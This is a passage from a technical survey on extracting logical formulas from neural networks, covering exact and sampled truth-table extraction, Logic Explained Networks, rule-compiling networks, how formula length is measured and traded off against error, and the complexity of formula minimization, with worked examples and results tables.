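Two ReLU networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in a finite number of steps. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1950s by Chen Chung Chang, which says that the axioms can turn any Łukasiewicz formula into any other with the same truth values. Additional axioms extend the result to rational and real weights. The result excludes networks with certain redundant parts, such as neurons that are always off or that exactly duplicate another neuron in the same layer.

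Rewriting can also simplify a network. One of their examples has the formula

(x and y) or ((not x and y) and (x and not y)).

The part after "or" requires both x and "not x". In Łukasiewicz logic, "x and not x" is always 0, even when x is a fraction, so the formula reduces to "x and y" and the neurons that compute the rest can be removed.

However, Zhang and Bölcskei have no practical method for finding the steps in general. A program could list every possible sequence until it reached the second formula, but this might take far too long. For yes-or-no inputs, rewriting rules can bring both formulas to the same full DNF, which gives an explicit sequence. Zhang and Bölcskei leave all other cases open. The theorem also does not identify the shortest formula for a network, which someone looking for an explanation would want.

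Writing a network as a single formula loses information about its layers. Zhang and Bölcskei give two networks with different layouts that both compute max(0, 6x - 5). The two networks' formulas each consist of six copies of x joined by "and" and differ only in their brackets. To preserve the layout, Zhang and Bölcskei use a "substitution graph", in which each neuron has its own formula that refers to neurons in the previous layer.

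This can also save a lot of space. For s = 10, the sawtooth needs 60 literals, six per repetition of the hat, instead of over a million in a single formula. As with named hidden neurons in Boolean formulas, a reader still has to know what each neuron stands for, which the graph does not show. The graph contains exactly the information needed to rebuild the original network, including every weight.

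## Building formulas from a network's answers

A formula extracted exactly from a network's weights encodes those weights as multipliers, repetitions or extra literals. Pedagogical methods avoid this by using only the network's answers, so the main question is which inputs to try.

### Filling in the truth table

A full truth table for n features requires 2^n queries to the network. At a million queries per second, this takes about one second for 20 features, nearly five hours for 34, and about 36 years for 50.

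Mereani and Howe (2019), in *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, extracted tables from networks that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that injects malicious code into a web application. Most features record whether a script contains a certain string, such as "alert", "<" or "eval". One network uses 16 features, so its table has 65,536 rows. The simplified formula has 2,560 terms, which together cover all the rows that the network labels benign. It classifies a script that matches none of these terms as malicious, and it agrees with the network on every row.

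Their main network used 34 features, which would need 17 billion rows. Mereani and Howe therefore built a table for only the 16 most useful features and estimated each row's answer in three steps:

1. Take 1,024 scripts from the training data.
2. In each script, overwrite the 16 features with the row's values and keep the script's own values for the other 18.
3. Run the network on all 1,024 and record the more common answer.

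This takes 67 million queries. Choosing the other 18 values at random worked badly because the results did not resemble real scripts. Mereani and Howe also built smaller tables the same way.

| Features in the table | Terms after simplification | Accuracy on 24,096 test scripts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91.96% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | 98.95% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 29 | 98.13% | 6.5 minutes |
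| 10 | 62 | 99.15% | 2.2 hours |
| 12 | 229 | 99.82% | 8.5 hours |
| 16 | 2,488 | 99.90% | 5.6 days |

The one-feature formula flags any script that contains "alert". It catches 8,070 of the 10,000 attacks and wrongly flags six of the 14,096 harmless scripts. Increasing the number of terms from three to 2,488 adds less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The network's accuracy is 99.88%. Mereani and Howe do not report fidelity, but the two accuracies give a lower bound for it. The formula and the network can disagree only on scripts that one of them misclassifies, so they agree on at least 99.7% of the test scripts. That is a strong result for real scripts, but the answer in a single row of the table is harder to judge, because a vote of 513 to 511 produces the same entry as a unanimous one. Recording the margin would show which rows depend on the 18 omitted features.

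### From examples to a formula

Hospital records can easily have 90 yes-or-no features. Even at a billion queries a second, that table would take 39 billion years. Another option is to query the network only on combinations that occur in the data, and to train it so that few features matter. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, and Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, developed this approach in two closely related papers. The procedure has seven steps:

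1. Describe each example by named concepts with scores from 0 to 1, such as "has a hooked bill". For photographs, a separate network first converts the pixels into concept scores. (Whether a score really tracks the concept's name is a separate problem.)
2. Train a network to predict the class from the concepts, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on few of them.
3. Round every concept score and every output at 0.5.
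4. For each example with an output of 1, write down the "and" of its literals, leaving out the concepts that the network hardly uses.
5. Rank these terms by how many examples each one covers.
6. Join them with "or", most common first, for as long as accuracy on a separate validation set keeps rising.
7. Simplify the result.

The two papers differ mainly in the second step. In Ciravegna and colleagues' µ network, the penalty shrinks the weights on the inputs. The program then removes every concept whose weights have a combined size less than half that of the strongest concept's weights.

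Barbiero and colleagues make the concepts compete. Let s_j be the sum of the absolute values of the weights leaving concept j. Its share of the importance is

a_j = e^(s_j/τ) / (e^(s_1/τ) + ... + e^(s_k/τ)),

where k is the number of concepts and τ is a setting called the temperature. The penalty is the entropy of these shares, -(a_1·log a_1 + ... + a_k·log a_k), which is lowest when one concept has all the importance. The network multiplies each concept's score by a_j divided by the largest share, and the formula keeps the concept only if that ratio is at least 0.5.

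Suppose three concepts have sums of 3, 2.8 and 1. With τ = 0.7, the ratios are 1, 0.75 and 0.06, so the formula keeps two concepts. With τ = 5, the ratios are 1, 0.96 and 0.67, so the formula keeps all three. Barbiero and colleagues used both values of τ, on different datasets. A concept with a ratio of 0.45 still reaches the network at almost half strength but never appears in the formula, so the formula and the network can give different answers.

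The sixth step can also lower fidelity because it measures the formula's accuracy against the true labels. A term that mostly covers the network's mistakes lowers this accuracy, so the procedure tends to leave it out. Measuring accuracy against the network's answers instead would avoid this.

### Exclusive or, worked by hand

"Exclusive or" (XOR) means "one or the other, but not both", as in Tsukimoto's network. Ciravegna and colleagues use XOR as their example, with inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). The table adds three examples and an irrelevant third concept, which the trained network has learned not to use. The outputs are made up.

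| c1 | c2 | c3 | Output | c1 and c2 rounded | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0, 1 | not c1 and c2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0, 1 | not c1 and c2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1, 0 | c1 and not c2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 1, 1 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0, 0 | none |

The term "not c1 and c2" covers two examples, so it goes first. If the four combinations of c1 and c2 are equally common in the validation set, this term alone is right 75% of the time. Adding "c1 and not c2" raises that to 100%. The two terms don't merge, so the final formula is

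(not c1 and c2) or (c1 and not c2).

If the procedure had kept c3, it would have produced three terms. The two with "not c1 and c2" would merge because they differ only in c3, but the third would stay "c1 and not c2 and not c3", because no example has c1 and c3 on and c2 off. The formula would then give "no" for that combination, although the network's answer doesn't depend on c3 and is "yes". Dropping concepts therefore shortens the formula and extends it to combinations missing from the data.

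### Results on four tasks

Both papers used the same four tasks: predicting whether an intensive-care patient will survive (MIMIC-II), whether a country is an electoral democracy (V-Dem), whether a handwritten digit is even (MNIST) and which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to (CUB). The formula's score in the table is its F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes. All figures are averages over several splits of the data, and all but the lengths are percentages.

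| Task | Method | Network's accuracy | Formula's score | Fidelity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | µ network | 80.0 | 71.8 | 88.4 | 15.8 |
| MIMIC-II | Entropy | 79.1 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 3.5 |
| V-Dem | µ network | 90.4 | 88.2 | 94.7 | 9.1 |
| V-Dem | Entropy | 94.5 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 3.1 |
| MNIST | µ network | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 80.5 |
| MNIST | Entropy | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 50.0 |
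| CUB | µ network | 92.2 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 14.7 |
| CUB | Entropy | 93.0 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 |

These were good results for 2021, especially the short formulas for birds. They were weakest on the hospital task, where one of the entropy method's formulas predicts recovery for a patient with no liver disease, stroke or cancer. That formula is easy to remember, but formulas of this kind disagreed with the network on about one patient in five.

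The same papers tested an older design, the ψ network, which extracts a formula from every neuron and then combines them. Its fidelity was 52% on MIMIC-II and 66% on MNIST. Both are yes-or-no tasks, so coin flips would match the network's answers about 50% of the time. This supports treating the network as a whole rather than neuron by neuron.

Decision trees trained directly on the labels were 81.6% accurate on the bird task, about 11 points below the entropy network, though the researchers had limited the trees' depth. The trees took eight seconds, the entropy method took about three minutes, and Bayesian Rule Lists, which searches for rules in the data, took about three days.

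### Filters small enough to tabulate

A designer can also build a large network from parts that are each small enough for a full truth table. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) do this in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* with filters, small units that slide along the list of features and apply the same calculation at each position. Each filter takes at most nine yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes or no, so at most 512 queries give its exact truth table, however complicated its internal arithmetic is.

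One of their examples is a filter with four inputs that outputs 1 only when the fourth is on and the others are off. The features are "male", "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK". The filter fits at two positions and so gives two rules:

- born in the US, not male, did not go to university, not married
- born in the UK, did not go to university, not married, not born in the US

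The last condition in the second rule, "not born in the US", is redundant because nobody is born in both countries. Benamira and colleagues mark the impossible rows of the table as "don't care". The simplification program then assigns those rows whichever values make the rule shorter, which here removes the redundant condition.

The network's final layer gives each rule a weight, adds up the weights of the rules that are true, and answers yes if the total is positive. One true rule therefore doesn't settle the answer, as it would in a single "or" of terms. The rules match the trained network exactly, but may not after an optional last step that removes filters whose tables nearly duplicate another filter's.

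On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a compact version had 130 rules with a total size of 673 and was 84.2% accurate. A larger version had 288 rules with a total size of 22,896 and was 85.1% accurate. Extraction took between 7 and 17 seconds. The method also produced 1,064 rules for one genetic dataset and 9,472 for another, each with more than 20,000 features.

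Exact rules can reveal problems that accuracy does not. A small model for Adult had a rule about whether a person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and Benamira and colleagues warn that such a model would probably do badly in South America. But having exact rules for a network is not a reason to use it. A linear model built from only 16 rules reached 85.2% accuracy on Adult, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers the better trade-off.

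### Hidden neurons as variables

*NEUROLOGIC* works on networks that nobody designed for extraction. It starts from a chosen hidden layer and looks for neurons that respond mainly to one class. For a neuron and a threshold t, it computes

purity = (share of the class's examples with activation of at least t) + (share of all other examples with activation below t).

A neuron with a purity of 2 separates the class perfectly, and one with a purity of 1 doesn't help separate it. The method picks the best threshold for each neuron, keeps the purest neurons for each class, and treats "this neuron is at or above its threshold" as a yes-or-no variable. Each example of the class then gives a term over these variables, and a decision tree condenses the terms into a shorter formula.

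At this point the formula still describes neurons, so for tables of measurements, a second decision tree learns which inputs activate each neuron. As the paper defines it, this tree learns only from examples of the neuron's own class, although the finished formula must also reject examples of other classes.

The paper compares *NEUROLOGIC* with two methods that extract rules layer by layer, ECLAIRE and the later CGXPLAIN. XOR is an artificial task in which only two of the ten inputs matter. MB-ER and MB-HIST involve identifying types of breast tumour, and MAGIC involves telling gamma rays from background particles. Each cell gives the fidelity, the number of terms and the running time.

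| Task | *NEUROLOGIC* | CGXPLAIN | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 90.3%, 10.8, 1.2 s | 92.4%, 3.6, 9.1 s | 91.4%, 87.0, 6.2 s |
| MB-ER | 92.7%, 5.8, 6.0 s | 94.7%, 5.9, 463 s | 94.7%, 48.3, 124 s |
| MB-HIST | 92.0%, 3.6, 2.3 s | 89.1%, 5.2, 285 s | 89.4%, 30.0, 175 s |
| MAGIC | 90.8%, 6.0, 17 s | 91.5%, 7.4, 45 s | 87.4%, 392, 240 s |

*NEUROLOGIC* is clearly the fastest of the three, and its fidelity is similar to theirs. The paper also says that its explanations are consistently the most concise, which is doubtful. On XOR, CGXPLAIN needs a third as many terms as *NEUROLOGIC*. The paper's figures for average term length probably mix two measures, since they give ECLAIRE 263 literals per term on a task with ten inputs. That number makes sense as a total across 87 terms, or about three literals each. If CGXPLAIN's figures are also totals, its formulas for MAGIC have about 12 literals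 in total, compared with about 22 for *NEUROLOGIC*, though *NEUROLOGIC*'s formulas would still be much shorter on MB-HIST.

The more unusual test used a DistilBERT network that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT is a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with six layers and 66 million weights. Formulas over neurons in layer 1 were 38.9% accurate. Accuracy rose with every layer and reached 80.58% at layer 6, compared with 80.59% for the network itself. The layer-6 formulas have about 540 literals across 114 terms. The five purest neurons per class were often enough, and adding more made the formulas for the early layers worse.

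The paper does not report fidelity for this test. The formulas and the network are each wrong on about 19.4% of tweets, and if they were never wrong on the same tweet, they would disagree on nearly 39%.

The method connects neurons to words by masking one word of a tweet at a time and checking whether a neuron's variable flips. For sadness, the words that mattered in layers 1 and 2 were mostly ones like "the", "i" and "of". "Sad" and "depression" appeared in the middle layers, and by layer 6 almost all were words like "sad", "lost", "nightmare" and "anxiety". Masking gives better evidence than a correlation would, because it shows the effect of changing the input. However, much of the performance comes from the neurons, and the readable rules, made of words and their positions, had an F1 score of only 0.499 for sadness. They beat a standard dictionary of emotional words, which scored 0.297,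 but leave out a lot of what the network has learned.

### Compiling the rules back into a network

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, go further and replace the network with rules. They train an ordinary network, fit a decision tree to its answers, turn the tree into rules, and compile these into a new network, which can only give answers that follow from the rules. The new network computes "a and b" as a·b and "a or b" as a + b - a·b.

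| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's accuracy | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 0.89 | 31 rules, 0.72 |
| Selected rules | 4 rules, 0.92 | 8 rules, 0.73 |

Alsowail and colleagues selected the rules using Shapley values, which measure how much a rule changes the output on average when it is added to each possible subset of the other rules. They also tested the breast-cancer rule set by removing each rule, pair and triple in turn, which took 469 runs. Accuracy was 0.89 with all the rules, fell to 0.36 without the most important one, and rose to 0.92 without three of the least useful.

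Deleting rules probably helps because two of the 14 are fallback rules, meant for patients whom the earlier rules don't cover. In the compiled network every rule applies to every patient, so fallback rules would conflict with the rest. Complete paths through a decision tree wouldn't conflict, because they never overlap. But these two rules can't both be complete paths, since each consists of a single condition, on a different measurement, and all paths through a tree start with the same question.

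The gain from selection is also small. The accuracies from the single-rule removals are all consistent with a test set of 171 patients, 30% of the 569 in the dataset. In a test set of that size, the rise from 0.89 to 0.92 means about five more patients were classified correctly. Alsowail and colleagues probably chose the rules using the same patients they used for the final score, in which case the 0.92 is somewhat inflated.

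Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity carefully but report no value for it. The accuracies imply that the four breast-cancer rules agree with the original network on at least 86% of patients, but the eight diabetes rules are guaranteed to agree on only 50%. The compiled network follows its own rules, so a hospital that used it would have an exact description of that network, but the rules would be a poor guide to the original one.

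### Combinations that nobody checked

A formula gives an answer for every combination of its variables, including combinations that never occurred in the data. Ciravegna and colleagues put "for every" in front of their formulas and state that they assume the formulas also hold for unseen combinations. Barbiero and colleagues note that their truth tables can have missing rows.

The digit task shows how much this leaves open. It has ten concepts, "zero" to "nine", and each image shows one digit, so apart from recognition errors the data contain only ten of the 1,024 possible combinations. The two papers contain three different formulas for "even":

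| Formula for "even" | Combinations on which it is true | No digit recognised | "Two" and "six" both on | "Two" and "three" both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of one, three, five, seven, nine (5 literals) | 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exactly one even digit and nothing else (50 literals) | 5 | No | No | No |
| Exclusive or of zero, two, four, six, eight | 512 | No | No | Yes |

All three formulas are right about all ten digits. A µ network produced the formula with five literals, and the entropy method produced the one with 50. Barbiero and colleagues say that only their method matched the logically correct formula, which they write with exclusive or. But the exclusive or of five statements is true whenever an odd number of them are true, so it differs from their 50-literal formula on 507 combinations. A blurred image could easily leave every concept below 0.5, and the only way to learn how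 the network responds to such an image is to query it. Someone could query the network on all 1,024 combinations almost instantly.

When several formulas fit the training data equally well, the training penalty can determine which one is extracted. Barbiero and colleagues built a small dataset with four inputs, in which the target is "exactly one of x1 and x2". The dataset contains only seven of the 16 possible input combinations, and x1 and x2 are both off whenever x3 or x4 is on. The formula "exactly one of x1 and x2, and neither x3 nor x4" therefore fits the data as well as the target does, but it gives a different answer on six of the nine missing combinations. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, the network kept x3 as a relevant input. With the entropy penalty, it dropped x3, and the extracted formula matched the target. The entropy penalty favors formulas with few inputs, which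 worked here because the researchers had chosen a target with few inputs.

Test data from the same source rarely reveal such differences. Barbiero and colleagues call their fidelity figures "out-of-distribution", but they measured them on held-out parts of the same datasets, where most of the combinations missing from the training data are also missing.

Mereani and Howe's script-attack dataset has 43,218 scripts, so at least a third of the 65,536 rows in the 16-feature table match no script. Some of these rows are impossible, since a script that contains "&#", for example, must also contain "&". Benamira and colleagues' "don't care" marks would suit such rows. Other rows are possible but unusual. The table from the 16-feature network and the one sampled from the 34-feature network agree on at least 99.6% of the test scripts, but the first labels 1,757 more rows malicious, so the two tables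 differ on at least 2.7% of all rows. An attacker can choose which strings to put in a script, and has good reason to try combinations that no earlier script contained.

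## How length is counted, and what a length limit costs

The formulas so far range from a single literal to tens of millions, but researchers do not always count the same thing, so a formula can be short by one count and long by another. Mereani and Howe report the number of terms, while Alexander and Mozer's M-of-N rules look short only because "at least five of" counts as a single connective.

### Five counts of one function

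The loan network computes "at least two of not D, G, J", which many formulas express exactly. The table measures four of them. The column for all symbols follows *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022), which counts each occurrence of a variable, each "not" and each connective between two parts, but not brackets. Depth is the number of nested layers of connectives.

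| Formula | Literals | Terms | All symbols | Depth | Distinct variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF with one term per row | 12 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| (not D and G) or (not D and J) or (G and J) | 6 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| (G and J) or (not D and (G or J)) | 5 | not a DNF | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| At least two of not D, G, J | 3 | not a DNF | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The second formula beats the third on depth and loses to it on literals and symbols.

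Counting terms can also rank formulas differently from counting symbols. In the digit task, "not one and not three and not five and not seven and not nine" has one term and 14 symbols, while "zero or two or four or six or eight" has five terms and nine symbols. Both formulas have five literals and give the right answer for all ten digits.

The number of distinct variables differs from the other counts because no rewriting can remove a variable that affects the function's output. It is also the crudest count, since "all ten inputs are on" and "an odd number of the ten inputs are on" both use ten variables, though the second needs a much longer DNF.

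### Functions with no short formula

Most functions have no short formula, because there are far fewer short formulas than functions. A function of ten variables has a truth table with 1,024 rows, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Any formula can be rewritten, without changing its number of literals, so that "not" applies only to single variables. In a rewritten formula with L literals, each literal is one of 20, each of the L - 1 connectives is "and" or "or", and there are at most 4^(L-1) ways to place the brackets. That makes fewer than 160^L formulas. For L = 130 this is about 2^952, so formulas of up to 130 literals can express fewer than one in 10^22 of the functions.

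Hirahara (2017) explains in *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* that most functions of n variables need on the order of 2^n/log n literals. A construction by Lupanov shows that this many literals is also enough for any function, even at depth three.

The counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that requires a long formula, but *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013) cites the two standard examples for DNFs.

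**Parity** is true when an odd number of inputs are on. If a term left out one of the ten variables, switching that variable would change the parity but not the term, so the term would be true on a row where parity is false. Each term must therefore contain all ten variables, which makes it true on only one row. Parity is true on 512 rows, so its DNF has 5,120 literals in 512 terms, the most terms that any function of ten variables needs.

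**Majority**, in the version "at least five of ten", needs the 252 terms mentioned earlier, one for each row with exactly five inputs on. A term that is true on such a row must contain all five inputs that are on, since otherwise it would stay true with only four on. Two such rows can't share a term, because it would have to contain at least six inputs and would then be false on both.

Adding a connective can make such a function short. With "exclusive or" (XOR), parity is "x1 XOR x2 XOR ... XOR x10", which has ten literals. With M-of-N rules, majority also has ten. But each connective helps mainly with its own function. M-of-N rules can express parity as "at least one but not two, or at least three but not four", and so on, but this takes ten rules of ten literals each, or 100 literals. A formula that uses only "and", "or", "not" and brackets is only slightly longer. Splitting the inputs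 into halves, and the halves into smaller groups, expresses parity in 112 literals.

Allowing XOR as a third connective makes little difference for most functions. It raises the upper bound on the number of formulas with L literals from 160^L to 240^L, but formulas of up to 120 literals still express fewer than one function in 10^23.

### Finding a shorter equivalent

An extraction method may return a long formula even when a short one exists. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, for example, returned a formula with 34 literals instead of six. The classic way to shorten a DNF is the Quine-McCluskey method. It starts from the truth-table rows with output 1 and merges terms until no term can lose another literal. It then looks for the smallest set of the resulting terms that covers all those rows.

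The second stage is harder than it sounds. Take the function "x, y and z are not all equal". Six merged terms are available, each covering two of the six rows with output 1. Three are enough:

(x and not z) or (y and not x) or (z and not y).

But the following formula is also exact:

(x and not z) or (y and not z) or (z and not x) or (z and not y).

Deleting any term or literal from this formula makes it wrong, so a program that only deletes would stop at eight literals instead of six.

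Heuristic minimizers such as Espresso, a program for designing circuits, get out of such dead ends by temporarily lengthening terms. In this example, "x and not z" can become "x and not y and not z", because "y and not z" already covers the row that the longer term leaves out. Removing "not z" then leaves "x and not y", which makes "z and not y" redundant, so three terms remain. This often works well, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest formula.

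No known method for finding the shortest equivalent formula is both fast and exact in every case. Deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of length at most k is a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the more familiar class NP, every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the obvious certificate is the shorter formula, but checking it means confirming that it agrees with the original on all 2^n rows of the truth table. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of this form, which ask whether something exists (a short formula) that meets a condition on every input (agreement with the original).

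*The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) proves that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions, so a fast program for it could be used, possibly several times, to solve any problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly. Researchers generally expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. A 1998 result had already settled the version for DNFs.

If the input is a full truth table rather than a formula, checking a candidate is quick relative to the size of the input, so the minimization problem drops to NP. The difficulty also depends on which connectives are allowed. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove in *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* that for every set of connectives, minimization is either solvable in polynomial time or coNP-hard. Formulas that use only XOR are easy to minimize because repeated variables cancel in pairs. But the thesis *The complexity of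 formula minimization* shows that adding a layer of XORs to a DNF-like formula leaves the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even though good heuristics exist for it.

Jaakkola and colleagues treat the shortest equivalent formula as an explanation of the original, and call finding it the general explanation problem. Their special explanation problem is to find the shortest formula that is true of a single given input and guarantees the same answer wherever it is true. For an applicant with debts, a guarantor and a job, the special explanation of the bank's yes is "G and J". Deciding whether a special explanation of a given length exists is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so explaining one decision is not necessarily easier than explaining them all.

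### Fixing the length first

The 2022 paper also allows for error by looking for the shortest formula within a given distance of the original. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) instead fix a maximum length and look for the formula with the least error. Their program describes all formulas up to that length to an answer set solver, a general tool for search problems written as logical rules. The solver minimizes errors first and length second.

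They tested this on three datasets, predicting whether a loan applicant is acceptable, whether a breast tumour is benign and whether a radar reading of the upper atmosphere is good. They turned each numerical measurement into a yes-or-no feature by asking whether it is above the median. For each dataset, they fitted formulas of increasing length to half the examples and tested them on the other half. The table shows the lengths they suggest for one split.

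| Dataset | Examples | Features | Symbols | Literals | Test error | Lowest error they cite for other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 | 68 | 6 | 3 | 27% | 24% |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 7 | 4 | 14% | 4% |

The credit formula rejects an applicant only if they have a negative account balance, want a loan of above-median duration, and do not work at management level. It's easy to read, and its error is close to the best one cited. However, 700 of the 1,000 applicants have the label "good", so approving everyone would be wrong on only 30%. The breast cancer result is much more impressive when compared with always guessing the most common label.

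On all three datasets, the training error kept falling as the formulas grew, while the test error levelled off. Jaakkola and colleagues call this overfitting and use it to decide when to stop lengthening the formulas. Beyond that point, longer formulas predict no better, though not much worse. The test errors in the table are probably slightly too low, because the same test examples were used in choosing the length.

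An example with two patients shows why the gap exists. They have the same value for every feature, and their outcomes are like coin flips. Any formula is wrong half the time on new patients of this kind. In the data, however, the two outcomes agree half the time, and a formula can then get both right. When they disagree, it can get only one right. The best formula's average error on these two patients is therefore 25%, even though its error on new patients is 50%.

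Jaakkola and colleagues prove that with k features and n examples, this effect lowers the best achievable training error by at most ½√(2^k/n) on average. With three features and 1,000 examples, the limit is 4.5 percentage points. With ten features it is 51 points, which is too large to guarantee anything. The limit applies only to features chosen in advance. A search that can pick any three of 68 features has 50,116 sets to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that fits by luck.

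### Formulas for data and formulas for networks

These formulas predict the labels in a dataset, with no network involved, so their errors measure accuracy and not fidelity. Jaakkola and colleagues describe two ways to apply the same search to a trained classifier. The first runs the classifier on every combination of feature values and uses its outputs as the labels. The second does this only for examples drawn from the distribution that matters to the user. They do not test either method on a network.

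The case for short formulas changes when the target is a network. A network always gives the same answer to the same input, so identical examples never have conflicting labels. If the search uses every combination of input values, overfitting is impossible, and each additional literal that lowers the error captures something the network does. The only reason to limit length is then how much the reader can follow. If the search uses only a sample, overfitting is possible again.

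Kuusisto, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later took the opposite approach with Heiman and Turunen and put no limit on the length of fuzzy formulas.

### Charging for each literal

Instead of setting a limit, a method can charge for length and minimize

error + λ × length,

where λ is the price of one literal. The North bank from the earlier example shows how the price selects a formula. There, 60% of applicants have debts, 20% have a guarantor and 80% have a job. The table gives the most accurate formula of each length built from "and", "or" and "not", and its total cost at four prices. Errors and prices are in percentage points, and the lowest cost in each column is in bold.

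| Literals | Best formula | Error | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | **43.2** |
| 1 | not D | 16.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | **26.0** | 46.0 |
| 2 | not D or G | 8.8 | 9.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 | J and (not D or G) | 1.6 | 3.1 | **16.6** | 31.6 | 91.6 |
| 5 | (G and J) or (not D and (G or J)) | 0.0 | **2.5** | 25.0 | 50.0 | 150.0 |

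The table omits formulas with four literals because they do no better than those with three. The exact formula is best when λ is below 0.8, the formula with three literals is best between 0.8 and 7.2, "not D" is best between 7.2 and 27.2, and a constant is best above 27.2.

No per-literal penalty λ makes "not D or G" the single best formula. Going from one literal to two saves 7.2 points, and so does going from two to three, so all three lengths tie at λ = 7.2. At any other λ, either the one-literal or the three-literal formula scores better. A limit of two literals would select "not D or G", so a length limit and a per-literal penalty are not interchangeable.

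If all eight kinds of applicant are instead equally common, the lowest errors for zero to five literals are 50, 25, 25, 12.5, 12.5 and 0 percent. The exact formula has the lowest total of error and length penalty when λ is below 6.25, and a single literal has the lowest total when λ is between 6.25 and 25. The three-literal formulas, which were the closest approximations when each variable could appear only once, never have the lowest total on their own. If M-of-N rules are allowed, the exact rule needs only three literals and has the lowest total up to λ = 12.5.

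### Rule networks trained by integer programming

In *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026) build this kind of penalty into training. Each hidden neuron in their network is an "and" of some inputs, and the output neuron is an "or" of the hidden neurons. Because the network is a DNF from the start and every weight is 0 or 1, nothing has to be rounded or extracted afterwards.

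Integer programming means minimizing a weighted sum when some of the variables must be whole numbers and all of them must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here the whole-number variables are the weights. For an example whose correct answer is no, for instance, one inequality per term forces the program to record an error unless the term contains at least one condition that the example fails. The quantity to minimize is

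number of errors + α × √(n/m) × number of active weights,

where n is the number of training examples, m the number of features and α a setting. After tuning, they used α = 0.06 throughout.

This penalty per literal is small. Adult, the income dataset from the earlier work on truth-table filters, has more than 48,000 people and 130 yes-or-no features in this version. With nine tenths of the people used for training, one literal adds about as much to the penalty as one error, so a literal is worth adding if it corrects two people out of about 44,000. The penalty also covers every hidden neuron, including those the formula doesn't need. The solver fills these with copies of the simplest rule, which disappear from the final formula but still count in the total.

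On nine standard datasets, the networks averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for the best of four other rule and tree learners. They scored 100% on the mushroom data and on two of the three MONK tasks, which crystallized networks handled badly. Choosing whole-number weights directly seems to work much better here than pushing fractional weights towards whole numbers.

Size is still a problem. On Adult, 15 minutes of solving from scratch gave 76.07% accuracy, the same as answering "no" for everyone. Starting from the rules found by RIPPER, a fast greedy program, gave 84.87% in the same time. The best result, 85.52%, took two hours and required removing 70% of the connections that RIPPER had not used.

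Pammer and colleagues present their rule sets as compact and cognitively simple, but their results tables list only accuracies, not lengths, so it's impossible to tell what the length penalty achieved. Like the formulas of Jaakkola and colleagues, their networks learn from labels, so they replace an existing network rather than describe it. They could easily be trained on another network's outputs instead, and their error would then measure fidelity to that network.

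### How much brevity an error buys

The tables above cover particular datasets, but several theorems describe the trade-off between error and length more generally. In these theorems, error is the share of all rows on which the formula is wrong.

For parity, tolerating errors saves a great deal. Blais and Tan show that a DNF with 2^((1-2ε)n) terms can have an error of ε. For ten inputs and an error of 25%, this means 32 terms of five literals instead of 512 terms of ten. The construction splits the inputs into two groups of five and uses the formula

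"an even number of the first five are on, or an even number of the last five are on".

Each half takes 16 terms. If the total is odd, exactly one group is even, so the formula correctly outputs yes. If the total is even, either both groups are odd and the formula correctly outputs no, or both are even and it wrongly outputs yes. Both groups are even in a quarter of all rows. Blais and Tan also prove that a DNF with this error must have at least one term of five or more literals.

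The approximation has 160 literals, but the exact formula has 112 when written with nested brackets, so readers who don't mind the nesting can use a shorter formula with no errors.

Majority is even easier to approximate. An exact DNF for n inputs needs about 2^n/√n terms, but *Approximation by DNF* (2007) shows that 2^(O(√n)) terms are enough for any fixed error below one half. The constant in the exponent is unspecified, so the result doesn't give a definite number of terms for n = 10.

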